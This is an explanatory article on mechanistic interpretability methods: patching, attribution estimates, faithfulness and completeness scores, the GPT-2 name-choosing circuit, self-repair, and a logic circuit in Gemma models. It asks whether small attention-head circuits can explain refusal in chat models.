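# Can Small Attention-Head Circuits Explain Refusal in Chat Models?

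## What circuits, path patching and faithfulness scores are

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network's internal parts turn its input into its output. Much of their work is looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. The best-known circuits cover narrow tasks, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence, and consist mostly of attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from one place in a text to another.

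After its main training, a language model continues whatever text it gets. Developers turn it into a chat model through instruction tuning, which trains it further on instructions paired with good responses and often on ratings of its own answers. This training also teaches the model refusal, which means declining harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Whether a request is harmful depends on the meaning of the whole prompt, and instruction tuning usually adjusts weights in every layer, so there is no guarantee that a few heads produce refusal. The model could instead compute it in many places at once, and then a short list of heads would explain little of it. Researchers tell these two cases apart with a few measurements, which make sense only with a rough picture of how the model works.

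### How heads and MLPs add to the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From there on the model keeps one running sum of vectors at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer holds a number of attention heads and one MLP (a multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own). The heads move information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. Leaving out some rescaling:

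stream after the layer = stream before the layer + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever a head or MLP adds stays available to all later layers unless another head or MLP cancels it. A head in layer 3 can therefore act directly on an MLP in layer 20, so the number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of heads and MLPs. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 156 components, counting each head and each MLP as one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in it. Newer models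 of modest size have more components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B.

A head does two jobs, and Elhage and colleagues show that the mathematics keeps them apart. One job is choosing where to look. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it. Multiplying the query by each key gives a match score per position, and the head converts those scores into weights that sum to 1. The other job is choosing what to copy. At each position the head computes a value vector, takes the average of these vectors under the weights it has just found, and passes the result through an output matrix before adding it to the stream. If A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and x_j is the stream at position j, then:

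output of the head at i = W_O · Σ_j (A_ij · W_V · x_j)

The query and key matrices affect a head's output only through the attention weights A_ij. Given those weights, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O determine what information the head moves. Researchers can therefore test the two halves separately. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logic problems, does this by swapping a head's query, key or value one at a time.

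For example, after the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 strongly favours "athan" as the next token. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual explanation, which involves two heads, and then tests it. An early head always attends to the previous token, so at the position of "athan" it adds a vector encoding that the previous token was "N". At the second "N", a later head's query matches this vector, so that head gives most of its weight to "athan", copies the token forward and raises its logit. The two heads form a circuit because the output of the first feeds into the key of the second.

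MLPs have proved harder to interpret than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and called the omission a major weakness. A circuit made only of heads also leaves them out, and may miss a lot as a result. Li and Subramani searched for circuits that could include both heads and MLPs, and found that MLPs make up only about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. They used tasks such as addition and multiple-choice questions, so the figure does not carry over directly to refusal, but a study of refusal that looks only at heads assumes that MLPs can be left out, and it ought to test that assumption.

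### Activation patching in two directions

To find out what a component contributes, researchers change its output and see what happens at the end. The standard way is activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in the property of interest and as little else as possible, say "How do I break into a house?" and "How do I move into a house?". It also needs a score for the behaviour. Most studies use the logit difference, the model's score for one next token minus its score for another. For refusal this might be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". The procedure, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay it out, goes roughly like this:

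1. Run the model on one prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite the output of the chosen component with the value saved in step 1. Let all later layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched runs.
4. Repeat for every component under study.

The direction of patching determines what it tests. Putting values from the harmful prompt into the run on the harmless prompt tests sufficiency. If the model now refuses to explain how to move house, the patched values were enough to produce refusal. Putting values from the harmless prompt into the run on the harmful prompt tests necessity. If the refusal disappears, it depended on the values the patch replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda call the sufficiency test "denoising" and the necessity test "noising". They call the prompt that shows the behaviour "clean", so for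 refusal the "clean" prompt is the harmful one.

The two tests often disagree. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two heads responds to danger in the prompt. Patching harmful values into either head triggers refusal, so the sufficiency test finds both. The necessity test finds neither, because when one head is switched off, the other still triggers refusal. If the model instead refuses only when both heads respond, switching off either one stops the refusal, so the necessity test finds both. The sufficiency test then finds neither, because patching one head at a time doesn't trigger refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these as OR and AND arrangements and note that both occur in real transformers.

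A positive sufficiency test is also weaker evidence than it seems about which components compute a behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda give the toy example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Patching that neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already contains the result of everything upstream. Patching the head alone restores nothing, even though the head is essential. Similarly, a late head that restores refusal when patched may only be passing on a result that dozens of earlier components computed.

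*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects when researchers call a set of components *the* mechanism because patching it changes the behaviour. This result shows only that the set is sufficient to change the output. Another set might work equally well, and necessity is strictly a claim about what would have happened on a particular input without those components. The paper recommends patching in both directions as a practical but partial solution.

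Necessity tests can also understate a component's importance, because later components sometimes compensate when researchers remove an earlier one, a tendency known as self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation came to about 0.7 of the original contribution. At that rate, a head with a real effect of 1.0 on the logit difference would appear to have an effect of about 0.3. If a behaviour has strong backups, removing components one at a time could make every component look minor.

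The choice of prompts also limits the findings. Patching detects only components whose output differs between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses those that determine that the answer should be a country. It would also miss a component that makes refusal possible but behaves identically on harmful and harmless prompts. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are also longer or more aggressive in tone, patching will pick up components that track length or tone.

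Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a score because each component adds to the residual stream and so adds, nearly in proportion, to the logits. Probabilities work less well because raising a logit by 2 can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also rise when a patch simply damages the model and lowers the competing token's logit. Refusals also run to many tokens, while most circuit methods score only one, as Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) point out in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. The score therefore measures how a reply begins, and the rest has to be inferred.

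### Path patching

Path patching is activation patching limited to the connection between two chosen components. Ordinary activation patching changes what every later component receives, so it cannot show how two heads are linked. If patching head A changes the output, A may have affected the output directly, or it may have affected head B, which then changed the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching for the name-choosing task in GPT-2.

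To test the link from A to B, a researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations. She then works out what B's input would have been if A's output had come from the other prompt and every other head's output had stayed the same. She gives B that input and lets the layers after B run normally. Any change in the logit difference must have passed through the link. She can narrow the test to B's query, key or value, which shows whether A affects which positions B attends to or what B copies from them. Searches usually work backwards, first finding the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on towards the input.

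In the original method, Wang and colleagues count routes that run through MLPs as part of the direct connection between two heads. This simplifies the diagram, but it attributes whatever an MLP computes along the way to that connection. This matters for refusal because the finished diagram can make it look as if only heads are involved, even where MLPs contribute.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the technique from testing single links to testing whole hypotheses. A researcher lists the paths through the model that she thinks matter, feeds every other path the values from a different input, and measures how far the output moves. They also insist that a behaviour exists only relative to a dataset, because the same parts can act quite differently on different sets of prompts. They tried the method on the "Nathan" explanation above, in a two-layer model with 16 heads and no MLPs. On their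 scale, 0% means doing no better than ignoring the copying heads, and 100% means matching the original model's prediction error on every example. The minimal explanation reached 28.2%, so the textbook circuit was real but accounted for less than half of what the heads were doing. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, which pass on information about the same tokens, raised the score to 48.6%, and they had to refine the hypothesis further from there.

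### Attribution patching

Patching tens of thousands of connections one at a time is slow, and larger models make it worse. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate. It uses the gradient, meaning the slope of the score with respect to a component's value, which a single backward pass supplies for all components at once:

estimated effect = (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) · gradient of the score

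The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, but networks are nonlinear. If the gradient is near zero at the starting point, the estimated effect is also near zero, even when the full change would move the score a lot. Hanna and colleagues address this with attribution patching with integrated gradients, which blends the two inputs in several proportions and averages the gradients at each blend. Five blends were enough in their tests on GPT-2 small.

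The shortcuts are least reliable where refusal research most needs them to be accurate. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared plain attribution patching with real activation patching on a name-choosing task. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006, so the estimate was practically uninformative. Their replacement for the gradient raised the correlation to 0.956. But better methods can still produce different circuits. Li and Subramani ran both the integrated-gradients method and Jafari and colleagues' method on the same tasks and measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the integrated-gradients circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. A circuit found by one such search is therefore a candidate that researchers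 still have to test with real ablations.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To ablate a component is to remove its contribution, by setting its output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt. The main test of a circuit ablates everything *outside* it and asks how much of the behaviour is left. The answer is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

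Here m is the score, usually the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and 1 means it matches the full model (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, 2025).

In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 in favour of refusing on a set of harmful prompts. Setting every component to its average reduces the difference to 0.5. A proposed circuit of twenty heads, with everything else set to its average, gives a difference of 3.5. The circuit's faithfulness is therefore (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or about 0.86. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance, so this circuit meets their standard.

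Then the researcher does the reverse, ablating the twenty heads and leaving the rest of the model running. The logit difference is now 3.0.

| What runs normally | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| The circuit alone | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| Everything except the circuit | 3.0 | 0.71 |

The model without its supposed refusal circuit still refuses almost as firmly as before. A complete circuit includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, so this one is faithful but incomplete. Jafari and colleagues measure completeness as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, with an ideal value of 0. The two shares in the example add up to 1.57. They would add up to 1 if each component added its own portion to the score, so the higher total points to redundancy, meaning that the circuit and the rest of the model can each produce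 most of the refusal on their own.

Wang and colleagues define completeness more strictly. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave similar scores. They justify this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers if either one succeeds. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit but has missed half of the mechanism. Setting K to the whole circuit exposes the omission, because removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model can still use the second one. In the example above, this choice of K gives a score of 0.5 for the emptied circuit and 3.0 for the rest of the model, a gap of 2.5. Smaller subsets can reveal subtler gaps, but a circuit of twenty heads has more than a million subsets, so researchers test only a sample.

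A circuit can also be too big. The full model is always perfectly faithful and complete as an explanation of itself, but it explains nothing. Under the minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues, removing any component of the circuit must noticeably change the score once some set of other circuit components has been removed. Those others are removed first because some components are backups, which have no measurable effect until the part they duplicate is gone. Many studies skip this test. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit, and they suggest weighing size against performance, so that a circuit with 80% of the performance from 1% of the components is better than one with 90% from 10%.

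Faithfulness scores from different papers are hard to compare. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, notes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc. Wang and colleagues, for instance, report the gap between the model's score and the circuit's. In the example, that gap is 0.5, or 12.5% of the full model's 4.0, and the formula gives a faithfulness of 0.86. If the fully ablated model had scored 2.0 instead of 0.5, the gap would still be 12.5%, but the formula would give 0.75. The kind of ablation matters too, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes of method often shift the score significantly. *MIB* also computes faithfulness at several circuit sizes, to avoid relying on one arbitrary size, and reports the area under the resulting curve and the area between the curve and 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP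 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a research competition in finding circuits, uses the same two measures.

The second of those summaries exists because a higher score is not always better. Some heads suppress the behaviour, so a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1. Such a circuit describes the model poorly because it produces the behaviour more strongly than the full model does.

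Even a circuit that passes all these tests may not be specific to the behaviour. Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and the circuits of unrelated tasks. With the integrated-gradients method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the others did on average. With Jafari and colleagues' method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits did affect the tasks, but they consisted largely of MLPs that the model needs for nearly everything. This is a serious problem for refusal. If ablating a set of components stops a chat model from refusing, the researcher still has to show that the model can answer ordinary questions as well as before, and that ablating a random set of the same size and type does not have the same effect.

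### Two meanings of "distributed"

People who doubt that refusal has a small circuit often say that refusal is distributed. This can mean two separate things: that many components compute refusal, or that the model represents it along many directions in the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the underlying distinction between components and features. A component is a place where computation happens, whereas a feature is a hypothesis about a variable the model uses and can be pictured as a direction in the stream.

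A behaviour can be distributed in the first sense but not the second. For example, fifty components might each add a small vector to the stream, all pointing the same way, and each raise the logit difference for refusal by 0.07. Together they would account for the 3.5 gap between the full model and the ablated one in the example above. A researcher could measure or remove the single direction that represents refusal, but no small circuit would explain the computation. Reaching a faithfulness of 0.85 would take 43 of the fifty components, and removing any one of them would change the logit difference so little that a search with a sensible threshold might find none of them.

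Conversely, one head could equally write a different vector for fraud, for weapons and for self-harm. Elhage and colleagues note that a head typically works in a space of 64 or 128 dimensions, which leaves room for all three. Ablating that head would stop all three kinds of refusal, while removing any one direction would stop only one.

Researchers therefore test the two claims with different experiments. They patch and ablate components to investigate how many do the computing, and add or remove a vector in the residual stream to investigate how many directions carry the result. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a single direction can represent refusal, which is compatible with either two heads or two hundred components writing that direction.

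## The first well-known circuit: choosing a name in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. As far as they knew, this was the most detailed account yet of a language model's behaviour from input to output. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. By 2024 it was the most studied circuit in any language model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task as a test case. Other researchers have checked the circuit's scores and found that the results depend heavily on the method of measurement.

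### The prompts

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple rule solves it: list the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

The prompts combined 15 templates with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. Among all possible next words, the right name had an average probability of 49%.

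The researchers made counterfactual prompts by keeping the templates and putting in three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer. They called these ABC prompts and used them for both path patching and ablation. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output over ABC prompts from the same template.

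The choice of average matters a lot. Early in the project, the team averaged over the original prompts instead. Those prompts all repeat a name, so the average still contained the information that some name was repeated, and ablating the heads that detect repetition seemed to have very little effect.

### Tracing the heads backwards

The search started at the logits and worked back towards the input. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

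First, Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the logits at the last position. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. These "name movers" give an average of 0.59 of their attention to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. To test the copying on its own, the team passed names straight through the heads' value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that such "negative name movers" help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

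The team next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" more than to "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and their output lowers the name movers' attention to the first "John". The team named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

Their output could contain the repeated name itself or its position, so the team patched in outputs from prompts that changed one and kept the other. Position mattered more than the name. With a random name in the same position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the same name in the wrong position, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John".

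The team patched into the values of the S-inhibition heads and found heads that act at the second "John". Two of them, the duplicate-token heads, attend from there to the first "John". Two others are induction heads, which work like the copying head in the "Nathan" example and attend to the token after the first "John". By patching into the induction heads' keys, the team found the two previous-token heads they depend on. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three more heads with fuzzier versions of the same attention patterns.

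| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Lower the name movers' attention to "John" |
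| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help produce "Mary" after ablation of the name movers |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues describe it as 1.1% of the model because they count pairs of a head and a token position.

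The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which all run as usual when the team tests the circuit. Ablating one MLP at a time did little harm except in the first layer, where it reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model cannot do the task without them.

The team could test this explanation. If the model picks the name that appears only once, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause increased how often the model favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about "John" had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

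### How the circuit scored

Ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, a loss of 13%. Wang and colleagues therefore report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, a figure calculated from this gap alone rather than from the faithfulness formula.

An appendix to the same paper gives a different score for the complete circuit. Its table of minimality tests lists a score of 2.62 before the first name mover is removed, but the main text's figures imply about 3.10. If 2.62 is right, the circuit achieves 74% of the model's performance. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

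Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads. Its score was closer to the full model's, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for all 26 heads. A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have picked the smaller circuit, even though it is the less complete explanation. The smaller gap is probably partly because the negative name movers lower the score. According to the appendix, removing those two heads raises the circuit's score from 2.62 to 4.07.

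For the completeness test, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the team removed random subsets or whole groups, whereas the naive circuit matched the model visibly less well. The team then searched for subsets that would widen the gap, adding one head at a time, and the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of the subsets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The team couldn't say what the circuit was missing, and this search found similarly large gaps for the naive circuit.

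All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. After the other duplicate-token heads were removed, removing head 0.1 changed the score by 37% of the original logit difference. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the change was about 1%.

### What happens when the ablation changes

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders scored the same circuit in different ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but scored it by ablating whole heads, so heads in the circuit could still interact through connections that weren't part of it. When Miller and his co-authors ablated individual connections instead, the score rose substantially. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, which also used the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning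 the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Smaller changes also moved the score. It rose when they computed the ablation averages over more ABC prompts, and it was higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first. It fell when they replaced the averages with values from individual ABC prompts or ignored the circuit's token positions. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took a percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gives a substantially higher score.

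The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such values can arise when the full model barely prefers one name, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

Miller and colleagues think the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and they don't conclude that one method is right. Replacing outputs with their average over ABC prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting outputs to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must also include whatever leads the model to predict a name.

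Miller and colleagues demonstrated the point on a tiny transformer with a known algorithm for computing what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every input. Swapping in values from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary, but setting it to zero breaks the model. An earlier study had given three automatic search methods lower scores for missing such connections. All three found the correct circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to run the search and to define the correct circuit.

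The same question would apply to a refusal circuit. If a researcher replaces outputs with averages over harmless requests, the circuit doesn't have to include whatever makes the model treat the text as a request.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports circuits with extreme faithfulness scores, 3.48 in one model and 0.07 in another.

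### Stricter tests and random circuits

A faithfulness score is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put the IOI circuit and five others through a series of statistical tests. Two of the six were artificial circuits that programmers had written into small transformers, so the right answer was known. Three of the tests were deliberately strict:

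- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores the circuit.
- Independence: after ablation of the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing a connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

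The artificial circuits passed all three tests, and the IOI circuit failed all three. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections could be removed without reducing its faithfulness. Two circuits from toy models did somewhat better: one passed the independence and minimality tests, and the other passed only minimality.

A circuit can fail the strict tests because of small faults. One that scored 1% below the full model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, although most people would call it an excellent approximation. Shi and colleagues therefore added looser tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model, and ablating it did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size.

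One result makes that last comparison less convincing. When Shi and colleagues replaced values with those from altered prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the IOI circuit alone. This didn't happen when they set values to zero instead. They conclude that ablation damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

Causal scrubbing, another strict test, checks what each part of a circuit supposedly computes. If a head only detects that a name repeats, its output from any other prompt with a repeated name in the same place should work equally well. The researcher makes every swap that the hypothesis allows and measures how much of the behaviour remains. A member of Wang and colleagues' team later ran an informal version on the IOI circuit. With all MLPs along the circuit's paths allowed, the logit difference was 1.85, about half the original, with a standard deviation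 of 2.13 across prompts. A stricter version kept only the direct links between heads inside the circuit and retained 22% of the original logit difference.

The heads affect the choice of name far more than a random selection of heads would, but the published explanation of how they work together covers perhaps half of the effect. The 87% faithfulness figure is easy to misread as the share of the effect that has been explained.

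### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. These three heads had the strongest direct positive effect on the answer, yet the full model's logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to write "Mary" into the output. One of the negative name movers now pushed less strongly against "Mary", and the other, 10.7, began to push towards it.

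The appendix shows this effect inside the circuit. Removing head 9.9 lowers the score from 2.62 to 2.26, and then removing head 10.0 lowers it to 1.91. Removing head 9.6, the last name mover, raises it to 2.11, so judged by that step alone, head 9.6 would seem to hurt the task. Also removing six of the backup heads lowers the score to 0.81.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. So dropout can't be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unclear.

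They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output may also disrupt later layers.

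After the team ablated the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, those in layer 20 contributed more. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

Self-repair can therefore make ablation understate components' effects and rank them in the wrong order. At that rate of repair, a head with a direct effect of 1.0 would show an effect of only 0.3 and rank below a head with a direct effect of 0.4 and no backup. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation.

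They ablated whole attention layers on factual questions, so the 70% figure can't be used to estimate how much a model compensates for losing a single head, or how much refusal recovers after an ablation. Researchers can guard against such errors by removing heads in groups or by measuring direct effects with path patching.

### Errors in attribution patching

In larger models researchers usually start with attribution patching, and the gradient adds an error of its own. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of it to curvature, meaning that the slope changes along the way. Their correction adds a second term:

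estimated effect = slope · change + ½ · curvature · change²

The curvature that matters comes from the layers after the patched component. In three model families, this later curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for only the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang therefore compute the curvature term through the whole network, either in one step or in several smaller ones.

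They compared the estimates with real activation patching. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
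| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction worked well on the name-choosing task in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, the one-step version increased the error because the activations changed too much for a single curvature term to describe. Errors on factual recall were large both before and after the correction. Refusal may behave differently from both tasks.

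The IOI circuit shows how such errors can change a list of heads. Real patching ranks head 4.11, one of Wang and colleagues' previous-token heads, as the 7th most important in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, outside Zhang and Wang's top-20 cut-off. The correction raises it to 12th. A proposed warning score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, clearly flags 4.11. In Pythia-410M, the score flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

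Zhang and Wang report that their correction also improves results on the *MIB* benchmark, which scores whole circuits. A good score there doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for individual heads, which a study needs if it names particular heads. GIM, a gradient method designed for faithfulness at the level of connections, estimated individual components less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where they compared the two. Zhang and Wang don't consider this a failure of GIM, since it has a different aim.

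Better estimates also don't solve the problem of self-repair, in which later layers make up for a missing head. Zhang and Wang judge estimates against activation patching of one component at a time, so when self-repair occurs, even a perfectly accurate estimate will understate what the head does.

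## Tracking truth values in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters

The name task takes one simple rule, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. *A Implies B* looks for a circuit behind a task with several steps, in models up to about 200 times as large. Its researchers, at Purdue University and Google Research, gave Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B some rules and facts, then asked for the truth value of a variable. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 attention heads were enough to recover 94% of the model's preference for the right answer. This circuit scored higher than the GPT-2 circuit with half as many heads, but it covers only part of the reasoning.

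### The problem and its counterfactual

In a typical problem, the rules are "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T". Given that P is true, Q is false and S is true, the model must determine the truth value of R. It should reply with the shortest proof: "P is true. P or Q implies R; R True." Four or six worked examples at the start of the prompt show the format. All three are base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

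Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof for about 70% of the "or" problems and Gemma-2-9B for about 83%. Both did worse with "and", so the team tested them only on "or". Gemma-2-27B got 86% on the full set, which included both operators. Questions about the rule with a single premise were easier: Mistral-7B answered 96% of them correctly.

The analysis focuses on the first token of the answer, "P". To produce it, the model must find the rule that ends in R, check the facts about P and Q, and choose whichever of the two is true. So most of the reasoning has to happen before the model writes anything. On "or" problems, every incorrect proof had an error at this token.

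For activation patching, the team changed one token, so that the question asked about T instead of R. The rules and facts stay the same, but the right first token is now "S". The team patched one head at a time from the altered prompt into the original run and measured how far the answer moved:

score = (patched − original) / (altered − original)

Each term is the logit of "S" minus the logit of "P". A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it moved the model all the way to the other answer. Most experiments used 60 prompts.

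### One prompt through four groups of heads

Only a few heads in Gemma-2-9B had high scores. The team patched each head's query, key and value separately, examined where the head attends, and sorted the heads into four groups that act in sequence. The percentages below exclude attention to the worked examples.

1. Locating the rule: When the model reaches "R" in the question, head 19.11 gives more than 85% of its attention to the earlier "R" that concludes "P or Q implies R". It adds information about that rule to the residual stream at the question's "R". Patching its query alone shifts the answer, because the query determines which rule the head looks for. Heads 21.7, 22.5 and 23.12 behave similarly.
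2. Moving the rule: The model writes its answer after the colon in "Answer:". From that colon, head 23.6 gives about half of its attention to "R" in the question, around five times as much as to any other token. It attends there whichever variable the question names, and only patching its value makes a difference. The head therefore copies from a fixed place whatever the locating heads have left there. Heads 20.7 and 24.15 do the same job.
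3. Processing the facts: Also from the colon, head 26.12 gives about 60% of its attention to the sentence "P is true". Heads 24.5, 25.7 and 26.0 belong to this group too.
4. Deciding: Head 30.9 gives about 80% of its attention to the variable "P" itself, on prompts that the model gets right. Head 28.12 is similar.

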